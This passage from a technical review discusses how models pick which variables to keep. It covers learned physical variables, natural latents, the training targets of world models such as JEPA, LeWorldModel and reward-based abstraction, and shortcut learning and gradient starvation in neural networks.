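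Someone has to set this range independently of the successes used to support the variable. Otherwise, a defender can reclassify each failure as a relevant change, and the claim can never be shown to be wrong. More test cases from the same source don't help much, because they add evidence only within the range already observed.

The learned rule for the magnet passes this test. The theory of universality fixes the range, and the proof by Gordon and colleagues explains why the training objective should find the right variable. The exponent and the dimer result check the method against values physicists knew independently. Freeborn points out that none of this depends on recognising the learned rule as majority rule, so the same argument could validate a variable that nobody can interpret.

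Freeborn's contrasting case is softness, a variable that Ekin Cubuk and colleagues introduced in 2015 for liquids that form glasses. As such a liquid cools, its motion slows by many orders of magnitude while its visible structure barely changes. Most particles stay put, and small groups suddenly rearrange. Cubuk's team described the distances and angles between each particle and its neighbours with a list of numbers F. They then trained a classifier to separate particles about to rearrange from stable ones. Softness is the classifier's score:

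S = w·F − c

The weights w and the constant c come from training. In later simulations that Freeborn cites, about 90% of the particles on the verge of rearranging had positive softness. The probability of rearrangement also followed the form expected if softness sets an energy barrier ΔE:

P(rearrange | S) ∝ exp[A(S) − ΔE(S)/T]

The term A(S) accounts for the number of ways to rearrange, and the barrier varied roughly linearly with softness, S. This is impressive for a weighted sum of local measurements. But nobody has identified softness with density, stress or any other known property, and no accepted theory of glasses specifies whether the barrier relation should still hold when the material, density or cooling procedure changes. Freeborn concludes that softness is uncertified, which does not mean it has been shown to be a proxy.

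The fitted barrier may also be unreliable. Freeborn describes a 2024 test by Arabind Swain, Sean Ridout and Ilya Nemenman, who applied the softness procedure to a solvable model with a known barrier. The procedure recovered the true value when it had clean inputs and unlimited data. With realistic amounts of data, it gave a barrier that was too low, although its predictions remained accurate and the formula still appeared to fit. Adding a measurement that merely correlated with the true cause could also cause errors, even with plenty of data. The test shows that a good fit to the barrier formula is weak evidence that softness controls the barrier, though it doesn't show that softness fails in real glasses.

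To certify softness, Freeborn would want a theory from which researchers can first identify a change that should leave the barrier relation intact and then derive a testable consequence. Ridout, Indrajit Tah and Andrea Liu made a start in 2023 with a model in which each particle's softness sets its barrier, which gives qualitative predictions about the effect of density. Freeborn thinks it is too early to count this as certification, because researchers are still revising the model's scope and could accommodate a failed prediction by narrowing that scope.

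The magnet meets this demanding standard only because physicists had spent decades on its theory and already knew about block spins. Where learned variables would be most useful, there is usually less theory to fix the range. Freeborn expects the problem to recur in such fields and suggests looking at turbulence closures, which fits the turbulence models that nobody tested on a new kind of flow. A model builder without a theory can still write down which changes should make no difference before running the tests. This prevents the builder from redefining the range after a failure, though it falls short of certification.

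### Natural abstractions and natural latents

John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) sets out a more ambitious proposal, that the world largely determines which summaries are worth keeping, so very different learners will find the same ones. One part of the hypothesis is that, for most systems, the information about the system that is relevant far away from it has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. The other is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately these summaries as their concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review of the work, separates the claim that minds converge from the mathematical description of what they would converge on. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

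Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the mathematical side its clearest form. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Take two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements of two distant parts of a system. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: p(x₁,x₂|λ) = p(x₁|λ) p(x₂|λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0

H(Λ|X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after observing X₁. Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, and redundancy means that Λ can be determined from either of them alone. In practice, both conditions hold only approximately, with a small error measured in bits.

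*A visual guide to natural latents* uses the example of a garden of tulips and sunflowers, where a red flower must be a tulip and one over 1.5 metres tall must be a sunflower. The species is a natural latent between colour and height if either one reveals it (redundancy) and they are unrelated once it is known (mediation). The bias of a die mediates between its rolls but is not redundant, because a single roll gives little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell's example from physics is a gas at equilibrium. Well-separated regions have the same temperature, and their molecular details are independent once the temperature is known.

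Their main theorem concerns two agents who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. The first agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of the other agent's, whatever that is, if and only if its own latent is natural. If it is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine it. The other agent's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must determine the first agent's latent too. Conversely, X₁ is itself a mediator, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once it is known, and so is X₂. The other agent could use either as its latent, so the guarantee holds only if each of them determines the first agent's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

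Natural latents do not always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, and the definition can exclude a variable that the renormalization group keeps as relevant. In the cold phase of the dimer model, the choice among the four regular patterns is close to a natural latent, because any large block reveals it and it accounts for the 2 bits that distant regions share. At the critical point of the Ising magnet, the relevant variable is a block's magnetisation, which fails the redundancy condition because a small block far away reveals very little about it.

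The theorem, like the definition of a sufficient representation, assumes a fixed distribution, so its guarantee doesn't carry over when the distribution shifts. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the cause and the cue from the earlier worked example, the cause is an approximate natural latent only while the two mostly agree.

### The objection that relevance depends on purpose

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners converge on the same summaries mainly because the learners are alike. Its example is a game in which a player moves a cursor around a 6 × 6 board of black and white pixels and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the 4 × 4 centre. Both see the whole board and have to use a short program, so they differ only in their goals.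 The first would presumably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre". The post suggests that if the hypothesis that learners converge holds only for those with similar senses, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

The game is a fair counterexample to the idea that all learners converge, but a weaker objection to natural latents. If each pixel starts random and independent of the others, the pixels share no information, so the only natural latent is a constant and there is nothing for learners to converge on. One commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. Each player would then have a reason to learn the other's concepts, because those concepts help predict which pixels the other will flip.

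Wentworth replied that agents with different goals should still converge on natural abstractions, and that finding they don't would be a standard way to refute the hypothesis. He limits this claim to capable agents whose goals reward general skills. Weaker agents may use only some of the natural abstractions, but these should form a discrete set, so we should not find agents using a continuum of concepts in between. Wentworth also accepts that an agent can reason correctly without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. He claims that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both correct and computationally efficient.

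This makes the hypothesis testable in principle. But it covers only general agents, so a defender can describe any agent that fails to converge as too narrow. By Freeborn's standard, someone would have to specify in advance which agents count, and Wentworth's reply doesn't do so precisely.

The objection is only partly right, as the example of a gas shows. Suppose someone wants to know only where one particular molecule will be in an hour. The pressure of the gas is almost no help, but collisions amplify tiny errors so quickly that no feasible measurement of the molecules would help much more. This goal makes the usual summary useless without making another one available.

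When several summaries are available, the choice between them depends on the purpose, as with the transcript of recorded speech. Even the theorem of Gordon and colleagues applies to magnets only because they chose distant surroundings as the target. Kline and Palmer consider other targets, for variables that are jointly Gaussian. If knowing the target halves a feature's variance, the information bottleneck keeps that feature only when β exceeds 2. If knowing the target reduces the variance by a tenth, β must exceed 10. Successive compressions combine like steps of the renormalization group, with β/(β − 1) in place of the length factor b, so two compressions at β = 2 are equivalent to one that coarsens by a factor of 4. The calculation doesn't involve distance, so when the target is a biological function, the features that survive the most compression are those that predict that function,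 whatever their physical size.

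## Choosing the training target that decides what is kept

Kline and Palmer's calculation lets the modeller choose the target, and that choice largely determines what information a model discards. The choice is especially open for a world model, a learned model that represents the state of an external system and predicts how that state will change. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) orders world models by how much of their input the training target makes them preserve. Some must reconstruct every pixel of a video frame, others predict only their own future representation, and others keep only what affects reward. Kim considers a representation good if it keeps what its task requires and drops what would interfere, and so does not treat this order as a ranking.

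Suppose a robot sorts parcels into two bins, and a camera takes a picture before each parcel. Four things vary between pictures. The arm's position depends on where it was before and how it last moved. Sunlight moves slowly across the back wall. Leaves shake at random outside a large window. A small lamp shows the correct bin for each parcel, which also varies at random. Only the arm and the lamp matter for the task, and the representation is too small to hold all four.

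### Reconstructing the observation

With a reconstruction target, one network compresses each picture o into a representation z, which researchers in this field call a latent, and a second network, the decoder, turns z back into a picture. Training minimises the squared difference between the two:

‖o − decoder(z)‖²

Every pixel counts equally in the training loss, so keeping a variable reduces the loss in proportion to how much of the variation in the picture it explains. If the predictor has limited capacity, it will keep the leaves and the sunlight before the lamp, which covers a few pixels.

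That is bad for this robot, but reconstruction has advantages. The designer doesn't have to know what the model will be used for. A latent that was the same for every picture would reconstruct them badly, so training discourages this. People can also compare the rebuilt picture with the original to see what is missing. Kim thinks reconstruction can help when a task depends on geometry or on tying the latent to the physical scene, and hurts when limited capacity is used on details that don't affect action.

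### Predicting the representation instead

Yann LeCun argues that a model of the world should not have to describe it in full. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of driving, which requires anticipating the other cars but not the movement of individual leaves. LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. A JEPA can therefore ignore details that are irrelevant and unpredictable, while generative models have to predict every detail (LeCun, 2026). LeCun (2025) compares the approach to traditional physics, where the modeller finds a few state variables, extracts them from measurements and predicts how an experiment will change them. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models on this principle.

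Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, present a JEPA whose training loss has only two terms:

ẑₜ₊₁ = predictor(zₜ, aₜ)

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

Here zₜ is the latent of the current frame, aₜ is the action, and Z is a batch of latents. The first term alone has a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every frame to the same point, which makes the predictions perfect. SIGReg prevents this by checking the batch along 1,024 random directions and penalising any departure from a bell curve of fixed width.

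The model plans by encoding a picture of the goal, predicting where different sequences of actions lead, and choosing the sequence that ends closest to the goal's latent. It has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. Because it reduces each frame to 192 numbers, it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image network. It also succeeds more often than DINO-WM on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target position. On TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, it does worse than two earlier methods. Maes and colleagues suggest that such simple scenes vary in too few ways for their latents to follow a bell curve in 192 dimensions.

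In another test, the model's prediction error jumped when an object suddenly moved elsewhere, but did not rise significantly when a colour suddenly changed. If colour doesn't matter, this is what we would expect from LeCun's argument.

*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) compared reconstruction with JEPA on artificial data. Each observation had 20 numbers that mixed a four-number signal with a distractor, and each model had a four-number latent. Without the distractor, a reconstructing model recovered the signal with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.00, against 0.93 for the JEPA. With the strongest distractor, the reconstructing model fell to 0.50, while the JEPA still scored 0.93. A model that predicted the full next observation scored 0.58, only slightly better than reconstruction.

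Huang's conclusion that a JEPA ignores noise regardless of its size depends on how predictable the noise is, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a latent has space for one number and could use it for either of two independent variables. The swaying of branches has variance 10 and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames, while a car's position has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99.

- Keeping the branches reduces the error of a reconstruction by 10, and keeping the car reduces it by 1.
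- For a model that predicts the next frame in full, the reductions are 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and 1 × 0.99² = 0.98, so the branches still win.
- A JEPA that gives its latent a fixed variance of 1 has an error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 with the branches and 1 − 0.99² = 0.02 with the car, so it keeps the car.

If we swap the two correlations, the JEPA keeps the branches. Huang's signal was a steady rotation with a little noise, while the distractor kept only 90% of its value at each step. The signal was therefore more predictable, and the experiment didn't test a distractor that was more predictable than the signal.

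The calculation also narrows LeCun's argument. Leaves that move entirely at random have zero correlation between frames, so even a model that predicts the full next frame gains nothing by keeping them in its latent. A JEPA's advantage is greatest for details that are partly predictable and take up much of the picture. In his slides, LeCun goes further and says that token-based generative models simply don't work on high-dimensional, noisy data. That seems too strong, since Maes and colleagues list generative models that successfully simulate games such as Minecraft, though game images are cleaner than camera footage.

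Predictability is also different from relevance, and a JEPA's loss measures only predictability. The sunlight in the robot's pictures is predictable but irrelevant. The lamp is essential, but what it will show can't be predicted from earlier pictures and, given the robot's actions, doesn't affect later ones. The loss therefore encourages a JEPA to keep the sunlight and drop the lamp.

### Keeping only what affects reward

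A target based on reward would keep the lamp. The strictest version uses bisimulation, a rule for when a model may treat two states s and s′ as the same:

r(s,a) = r(s′,a) and p(C|s,a) = p(C|s′,a)

for every action a and every class C of states that the model merges. Here r is the expected reward. The second equation is Kemeny and Snell's condition for merging the states of a Markov chain, applied to each action separately, and the first adds that merged states must pay the same. Pictures that differ only in the leaves or the sunlight meet both conditions. Pictures that differ in the lamp fail the first, because the same movement earns a reward in one case and not in the other.

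Value equivalence asks for less. The value v of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, and a planner can calculate it by looking one step ahead:

r(s,a) + γ E[v(next state)]

The factor γ, below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A model is value-equivalent to the real system if this calculation gives the same result for both, for the policies and values that matter. The model can therefore treat two next states as the same even if they behave quite differently, as long as they have the same value. Kim classes MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as value-equivalent. It plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and good moves without reconstructing the screen.

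Decision theory can also put a price on forgetting a variable u. The value of information is the extra reward an agent can expect from knowing u before choosing an action:

E_u[ maxₐ E(r|a,u) ] − maxₐ E(r|a)

If the right bin earns 1 and the wrong one 0, knowing what the lamp shows raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so the lamp is worth 0.5, while the leaves and the sunlight are worth nothing. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo propose that people choose the variables in their causal explanations by a similar trade-off. In six studies with 2,364 participants, people generally favoured simpler causal claims and accepted a loss of information more readily when it would not affect their decisions. For example, an epidemiologist is unlikely to care which hand smokers use to hold their cigarettes.

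The drawback is that the reward must be known during training and stay the same afterwards. If the company later wants the robot to sort parcels by colour, the latent may not contain colour, because it was irrelevant to the old reward. Neither condition for safe omission covers this case, since both take the outcome y as fixed. Huang similarly objects that models that mix the reward into what they learn about the world typically need more training for a new task. A JEPA like LeWorldModel needs no rewards during training.

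The table shows what each target favours in the robot's pictures when space is short.

| What varies | Reconstruction | JEPA | Reward and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the arm | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Sunlight on the wall | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Leaves outside | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Lamp | Probably dropped | Dropped | Kept |

### Predicting well and controlling well

Kim sets out three propositions about these targets, all of which follow from established theory. The first describes an ideal case in which prediction and control don't conflict. A belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden state of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done. With an exact belief state and known rules for transitions, observations and rewards, an agent has enough information to predict future observations and act optimally for any reward that depends on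 the hidden state. Conflicts appear when the latent holds less information than the exact belief state, as it does in practice.

According to the second proposition, a latent that is sufficient for prediction may still be insufficient for control. Q*(h,a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on. Two histories can lead to the same distribution of future observations and still have different values of Q*. In the lamp example, the later pictures have the same distribution for any given actions whatever the lamp shows, but the best action depends on what it shows. Huang proves that JEPA latents can be sufficient for optimal control, which is compatible with Kim's point that good prediction doesn't guarantee it. Kim therefore warns against treating accurate video prediction, or probes that read facts from a latent, as evidence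 that a model can plan. Testing that requires letting the model plan and counting how often it succeeds.

The third proposition is that watching a system is not enough to determine what other actions would have done. Suppose a model learns from recordings of a driver who brakes to a stop at every red light and never brakes at a green one. "Braking stops the car" and "red lights stop cars" fit the recordings equally well, but they imply different outcomes if the driver brakes at a green light. Adding a record of the pedal doesn't help, because the pedal and the light always change together. Kim says that a model needs interventions, assumptions about causes or some other constraint to tell such explanations apart.

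### A varied latent that loses the effects of actions

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVL-JEPA*, found that LeWorldModel represents the effects of actions poorly, even though it receives the actions as input. They trace this to what the loss rewards. Let Y be the future latent and X everything else available to the predictor. Keeping a component u reduces the expected squared error by

E[ tr Var( E[Y|X,u] | X ) ]

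This is how much the best prediction of Y varies with u once X is known, summed over the dimensions of Y. Keeping visual details that persist over time can reduce the error directly. An action's effect may depend on the current state in a complicated way, which provides a weaker training signal.

SIGReg doesn't prevent this loss, because it checks only how the latents in a batch are spread and doesn't use the actions that came between them. If the pictures are varied, the latents can pass the check while containing no information about what actions do. Qiao and colleagues call this failure causal dynamics information collapse. Unlike in ordinary collapse, the latents still vary, but two actions with different physical effects lead to nearly the same predicted change.

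To measure it, they took 100 states from TwoRoom and ran the same 12 action sequences from each, in the simulator and in the model. If the model represents consequences well, sequences that lead to very different places should give very different predicted latents. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation between the differences in where sequences led and the differences in predicted latents was only 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then deleted the directions in which its predictions varied most. Deleting up to five made little difference to how well the model chose between sequences, and deleting 16 or 20 improved its choices, so those directions evidently held mostly visual detail.

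Their remedy has two stages. In the first, an extra network has to work out which actions the agent took from the current latent z and the change Δz that followed. It bases its answer on

φ(z, Δz) − φ(z, 0)

where φ is the network's internal response. The subtraction removes whatever z alone would give, so the network can succeed only if the change in the latent reflects the action. In the second stage, they add slight noise to the current picture in about two-thirds of cases and train the model to predict the same clean future latent as before. A model could make noisy and clean pictures agree by discarding information, so they freeze the extra network but keep its loss active. If the model discards the effects of actions, that loss rises. They remove the extra network after training, which leaves planning unchanged.

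They then tested each part separately. These are the success rates on PushT, where the noise in the test was more than three times as strong as any used in training:

| Training | Clean pictures | Noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96.0% | 15.3% |
| With action prediction only | 95.5% | 10.0% |
| With noise alignment only | 91.6% | 31.3% |
| With both | 96.0% | 81.5% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both models were trained on noisy images. Between them, action prediction raises the success rate from 31.3% to 81.5%. Without that training, action prediction helps on this task only when the noise is weaker. At half the strength, it raises the success rate from 65.3% to 74.7%.

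On PushT, LeWorldModel must have kept the effects of actions to succeed 96% of the time on clean pictures, so "collapse" is too strong a word, but noise could easily obscure those effects. With moderate noise, switching actions changed the model's predicted latent about 2.4 times as much as the noise did. After both stages, the ratio was 19.

The combined method also helped with noise on TwoRoom (from 65.7% to 88.7%) and on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube (from 52.6% to 72.7%). On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, it reached 78.2%, but each of its two parts did better alone, at 82.6% and 84.0%. The method also helped with some changes that were not in training. With more saturated colours on PushT, it raised success from 14.0% to 62.0%. On Reacher, every method still succeeded less than about a third of the time when the brightness changed. All four tasks are simulations, and Qiao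 and colleagues trained each model with only two random seeds.

### The predictive-causal gap

Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, makes a much broader claim. When a system's surroundings are slower or less noisy than the system, a model trained to predict both will represent the surroundings instead, and more capacity won't help. The proof rests on an example with one system variable s and one surroundings variable e:

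sₜ₊₁ = 0.05 sₜ − 0.90 eₜ + noise of variance 0.05

eₜ₊₁ = 0.98 eₜ + noise of variance 0.10

The latent is a single number, y = s cos θ + e sin θ, and the model predicts its next value from its current one. If V is the variance of y and C is the covariance between successive values, the smallest possible squared error is

R = V − C²/V

In the long run, s has variance 2.312, e has variance 2.525, and their covariance is −2.342. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the first three rows below. The last row shows the latent that minimises the error divided by the latent's variance, which is the share of its variation that the model fails to predict.

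| Latent | Error | Variance | Error divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| System only (θ = 0°) | 0.174 | 2.312 | 0.075 |
| Surroundings only (θ = 90°) | 0.100 | 2.525 | 0.040 |
| Liu's optimum (θ = 43.7°) | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.998 |
| Smallest share unpredicted (θ = 118.5°) | 0.117 | 4.440 | 0.026 |

Liu's optimum has the smallest error because its latent varies so little, but it predicts almost nothing. The two variables nearly mirror each other, so adding them in almost equal amounts cancels most of what is predictable and leaves a small, noisy remainder. The best prediction has an error of 0.0740, while guessing the average every time would give 0.0742. Liu notes that the optimum coincides with the direction of smallest variance, but takes this as a reason why the information bottleneck can't fix the problem. The example also doesn't fit the theorem as Liu first states it, which says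 that the surroundings get more weight than the system. At 43.7°, the surroundings get a weight of 0.69 and the system gets 0.72.

Dividing the prediction error by the variance stops a latent from scoring well just because it varies little. It is also closer to how a JEPA with SIGReg works, because SIGReg pushes every direction of the latent towards the same variance. By this measure, a weaker form of the claim holds. The surroundings are easier to predict than the system (0.040 against 0.075), and the best latent gives them about 1.8 times as much weight. A latent that holds a single number and is trained to predict itself is therefore likely to give more weight to slow surroundings than to the system.

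Liu's theorem considers more flexible encoders, but only ones that produce a single number. A latent with two numbers could keep both the system variable s and the surroundings e, so the theorem does not show that more capacity is useless. The surroundings matter here because they largely determine what the system does next. Liu calculates that predicting the next s from the current s alone gives an error of 0.174, while predicting it from e alone gives 0.050, almost exactly the unavoidable noise. Because s lacks closure (its next value depends on more than its current one), the representation that Liu calls causal is a poor basis for predicting the system.

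Liu's larger experiments also have the problem of scale. In one, 2,695 small neural networks learned to encode systems of this kind. On average, 49% of an encoder's sensitivity was to the system variable, close to the 50% that a linear encoder pointing in a random direction would average. The networks' errors were 99.3% lower than those of the best linear encoders, which Liu presents as much better prediction. But Liu mentions no constraint on the scale of the networks' latents, and dividing a latent by 12 cuts its squared error by 99.3% without improving the prediction.

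In another experiment, with 10, 50 or 100 surroundings variables, the best linear latent ignored the system completely. Liu's figures imply an error of about 0.10 in every case, which is the noise variance of each surroundings variable. A latent that copies one such variable has this error whether the variable keeps 0.98 or 0.3 of its value at each step, so the measure can't distinguish a variable whose past explains 96% of its variance from one whose past explains 9%.

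Liu's partial remedy is to score predictions only on the system, not on its surroundings. Liu tested this by training 100 GRUs, small networks that read a sequence step by step, on an oscillator driven by slowly changing surroundings. All the networks received both the oscillator and the surroundings as input, but 51 had to predict both and 49 only the oscillator. Liu then made the surroundings decay three times as fast and doubled the size of their random kicks. The median error rose by a factor of 1.82 for the networks that predicted both and was unchanged (a factor of 1.00) for those that predicted only the oscillator.

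The two groups were predicting different things, so this result supports the remedy less strongly than it appears to. The random kicks contribute to the unavoidable error in proportion to their squared size, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for the oscillator and 0.2² = 0.04 for the surroundings. Doubling the kicks to the surroundings raises 0.04 to 0.16. If the first group's error covers both outputs, even a perfect predictor's error would rise by a factor of (0.09 + 0.16)/(0.09 + 0.04) = 1.92. For the oscillator alone, a perfect predictor's error would not change. The result could therefore look much the same whatever the networks had learned.

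Liu also compared the hidden unit that best tracked the surroundings with the one that best tracked the oscillator in each network. The unit tracking the surroundings had the stronger correlation in 55% of the first group and 24% of the second, but the margins were tiny. When Liu required the correlation to be at least 5% stronger, only one network in the first group and none in the second qualified, and Liu accepts that this evidence is weak. Scoring both groups on the oscillator alone would have been a fairer test of the remedy.

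## Predicting which features training will suppress

The training target determines which features are useful, but training can still leave out a feature that predicts the target perfectly. In feature suppression, a model fails to learn or use a predictive feature because another feature already lowers the loss, the number that training minimizes. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for such omissions, with different implications for which features a model will omit and whether more data or a larger model would correct the omission.

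### The MNIST-CIFAR experiment

The standard demonstration comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In one version, every picture in the first class combined a 0 with a car and every one in the second combined a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart.

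After training, they replaced one half of each picture with a randomly chosen one and measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random picture from one class above a random picture from the other. The AUC stayed at 1.0 when they replaced the photographs but fell to 0.5, which is chance, when they replaced the digits. All four image networks they tested relied on the digits alone. Training for longer doesn't seem to help. In a similar experiment, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found no improvement late in training on pictures where the digits no longer matched the label.

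In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got networks to use the photographs after all. Singular value decomposition splits any weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The strongest directions usually account for most of the matrix's output. Yunis trained a small network normally, took the three strongest input directions from each matrix, and trained a new network from scratch with those directions blocked. Each later round blocked three more directions per matrix.

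In the early rounds, giving a picture the other class's digit led to an error rate of nearly 100%, while swapping the photograph had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photograph led to an error rate of more than 60%. An ordinary training procedure can therefore learn from the photographs once the digits no longer make the task easy.

However, the later networks trained with this method made more errors on normal unseen pictures, because they had largely switched from one half to the other instead of using both. Sets of larger image networks trained this way did no better than sets trained independently. Yunis suggests that a large network can represent the same content again in a new direction, so blocking the old direction doesn't force it to learn different content.

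### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built artificial data in which they could set each separately.

Every case has a label y (+1 or −1), a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and in the main test of network size the sign of the shortcut matches it 85% of the time. Each feature is written into an input of 100 numbers along its own random direction, and the shortcut is then made 64 times larger relative to the core feature. This makes the shortcut more available but adds no information, since a model could divide by 64.

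The two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so an ideal classifier would use both. From these settings, it would give the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature and be right 90.7% of the time. Relying somewhat on the shortcut is therefore reasonable, and what matters is the excess. Hermann and colleagues test each model on an even grid of values of z_s and z_c. If ŷ is the model's answer, +1 or −1, their measure amounts to

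reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the ideal classifier

A model that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, and one that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1. One example of a trained network had a bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive, and deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, was enough to produce a bias.

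Their theory explains why one such layer suffices. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as fitting a weighted sum of fixed functions, which depend on the network's design and the data. For a linear network on this data, there is only one such function. Changing a feature's availability then changes the size of the fitted function, but not its shape. With a ReLU layer there are two functions, and changing a feature's availability alters the balance between them, so the shape changes too. They prove that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

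a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. For features that are 90% and 85% predictive, μ is 1.28 and 1.04. The shortcut should therefore win once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature, far below 64. The proof relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size.

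Outside artificial data, researchers don't set a feature's availability, so they have to measure it. In tests with pictures of a circle and a square, Hermann and colleagues found that a standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive than the smaller shape's. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity warranted, so the researchers inferred that the background was more available. Availability inferred from this reliance can't also explain it, but they then tested the background's effect directly by shrinking it or removing its colour. Either change made the networks better at recognising birds against misleading backgrounds.

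A feature's availability seems to depend on its contrast and consistency as well as its size in the image. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training picture, using the same position and colour for every picture in a class. They chose each pixel to differ strongly and consistently from what normally appears in that position. A ResNet-18, a common image network, normally reaches 94.0% accuracy on clean test pictures. When trained on the altered pictures, it reached 15.6%, compared with 10% for guessing.

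Highly available features can reduce accuracy even when conditions don't change. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images in which fine texture matters, such as tissue samples and fabrics. Networks relied mostly on a few low-frequency components, the broad variations in brightness caused by things like shading and camera effects, and missed more useful information in the fine detail. Removing the low-frequency components from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with added fog.

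Availability also depends on the model. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parity features, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer bit strings make the feature less available without changing its predictivity. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, coped better with noisy labels than plain multilayer networks did, but struggled more with long parities. Paren did not match the models for size or training settings, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference. Still, it would be risky to assume that availability measured on one kind of network holds for another.

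### Gradient starvation

Availability describes which feature tends to win, while gradient starvation explains how the winner can stop the other from being learned. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the loss on one case is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−m)), with m = y f(x)

Here f(x) is the network's output and m is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the size of that slope with respect to the margin is

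g = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

At a margin of 0, where the network is undecided, g is 0.5. At a margin of 2 it is 0.12, and at a margin of 5 it is 0.0067. A case that the network classifies confidently, with a margin of 5, therefore contributes about 75 times less to learning than it did at a margin of 0. The reduction applies to every feature in the case, including those the network hasn't learned yet.

Suppose two features both indicate the label perfectly, but the first is 10 times larger. For a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, the margin is m = 10w₁ + w₂. Training raises w₁ 10 times as fast as w₂, so if both start at zero, w₁ is always 10 times w₂. The first feature then supplies 10 × 10 = 100 times as much of the margin as the second. When the margin reaches 5, the first feature contributes 4.95 and the second 0.05. More training raises both contributions but doesn't change their shares.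 If the first feature later reverses sign, the margin becomes −4.90 and the model gives the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for a related case, in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a general definition. If s₁ is the strength of feature 1 in the training data and z₂* is the trained network's response to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

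dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. They proved this for very wide networks with two classes, when the features overlap in the same examples and the first is stronger. This notion of strength combines predictivity and availability, as Hermann and colleagues point out, so we can't use it to tell which is responsible.

A small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on two curved groups of points that overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, and it learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When they moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers made no difference.

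The larger feature dominates in the linear example above, which seems to contradict the finding that linear models have little availability bias. The results differ because the data differ. In the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues, neither feature is perfectly predictive, so a linear model keeps making errors. Training on these errors moves the weights towards the best combination of features, which is the same however the features are scaled. When one feature is perfectly predictive, the errors disappear before the weights reach that combination.

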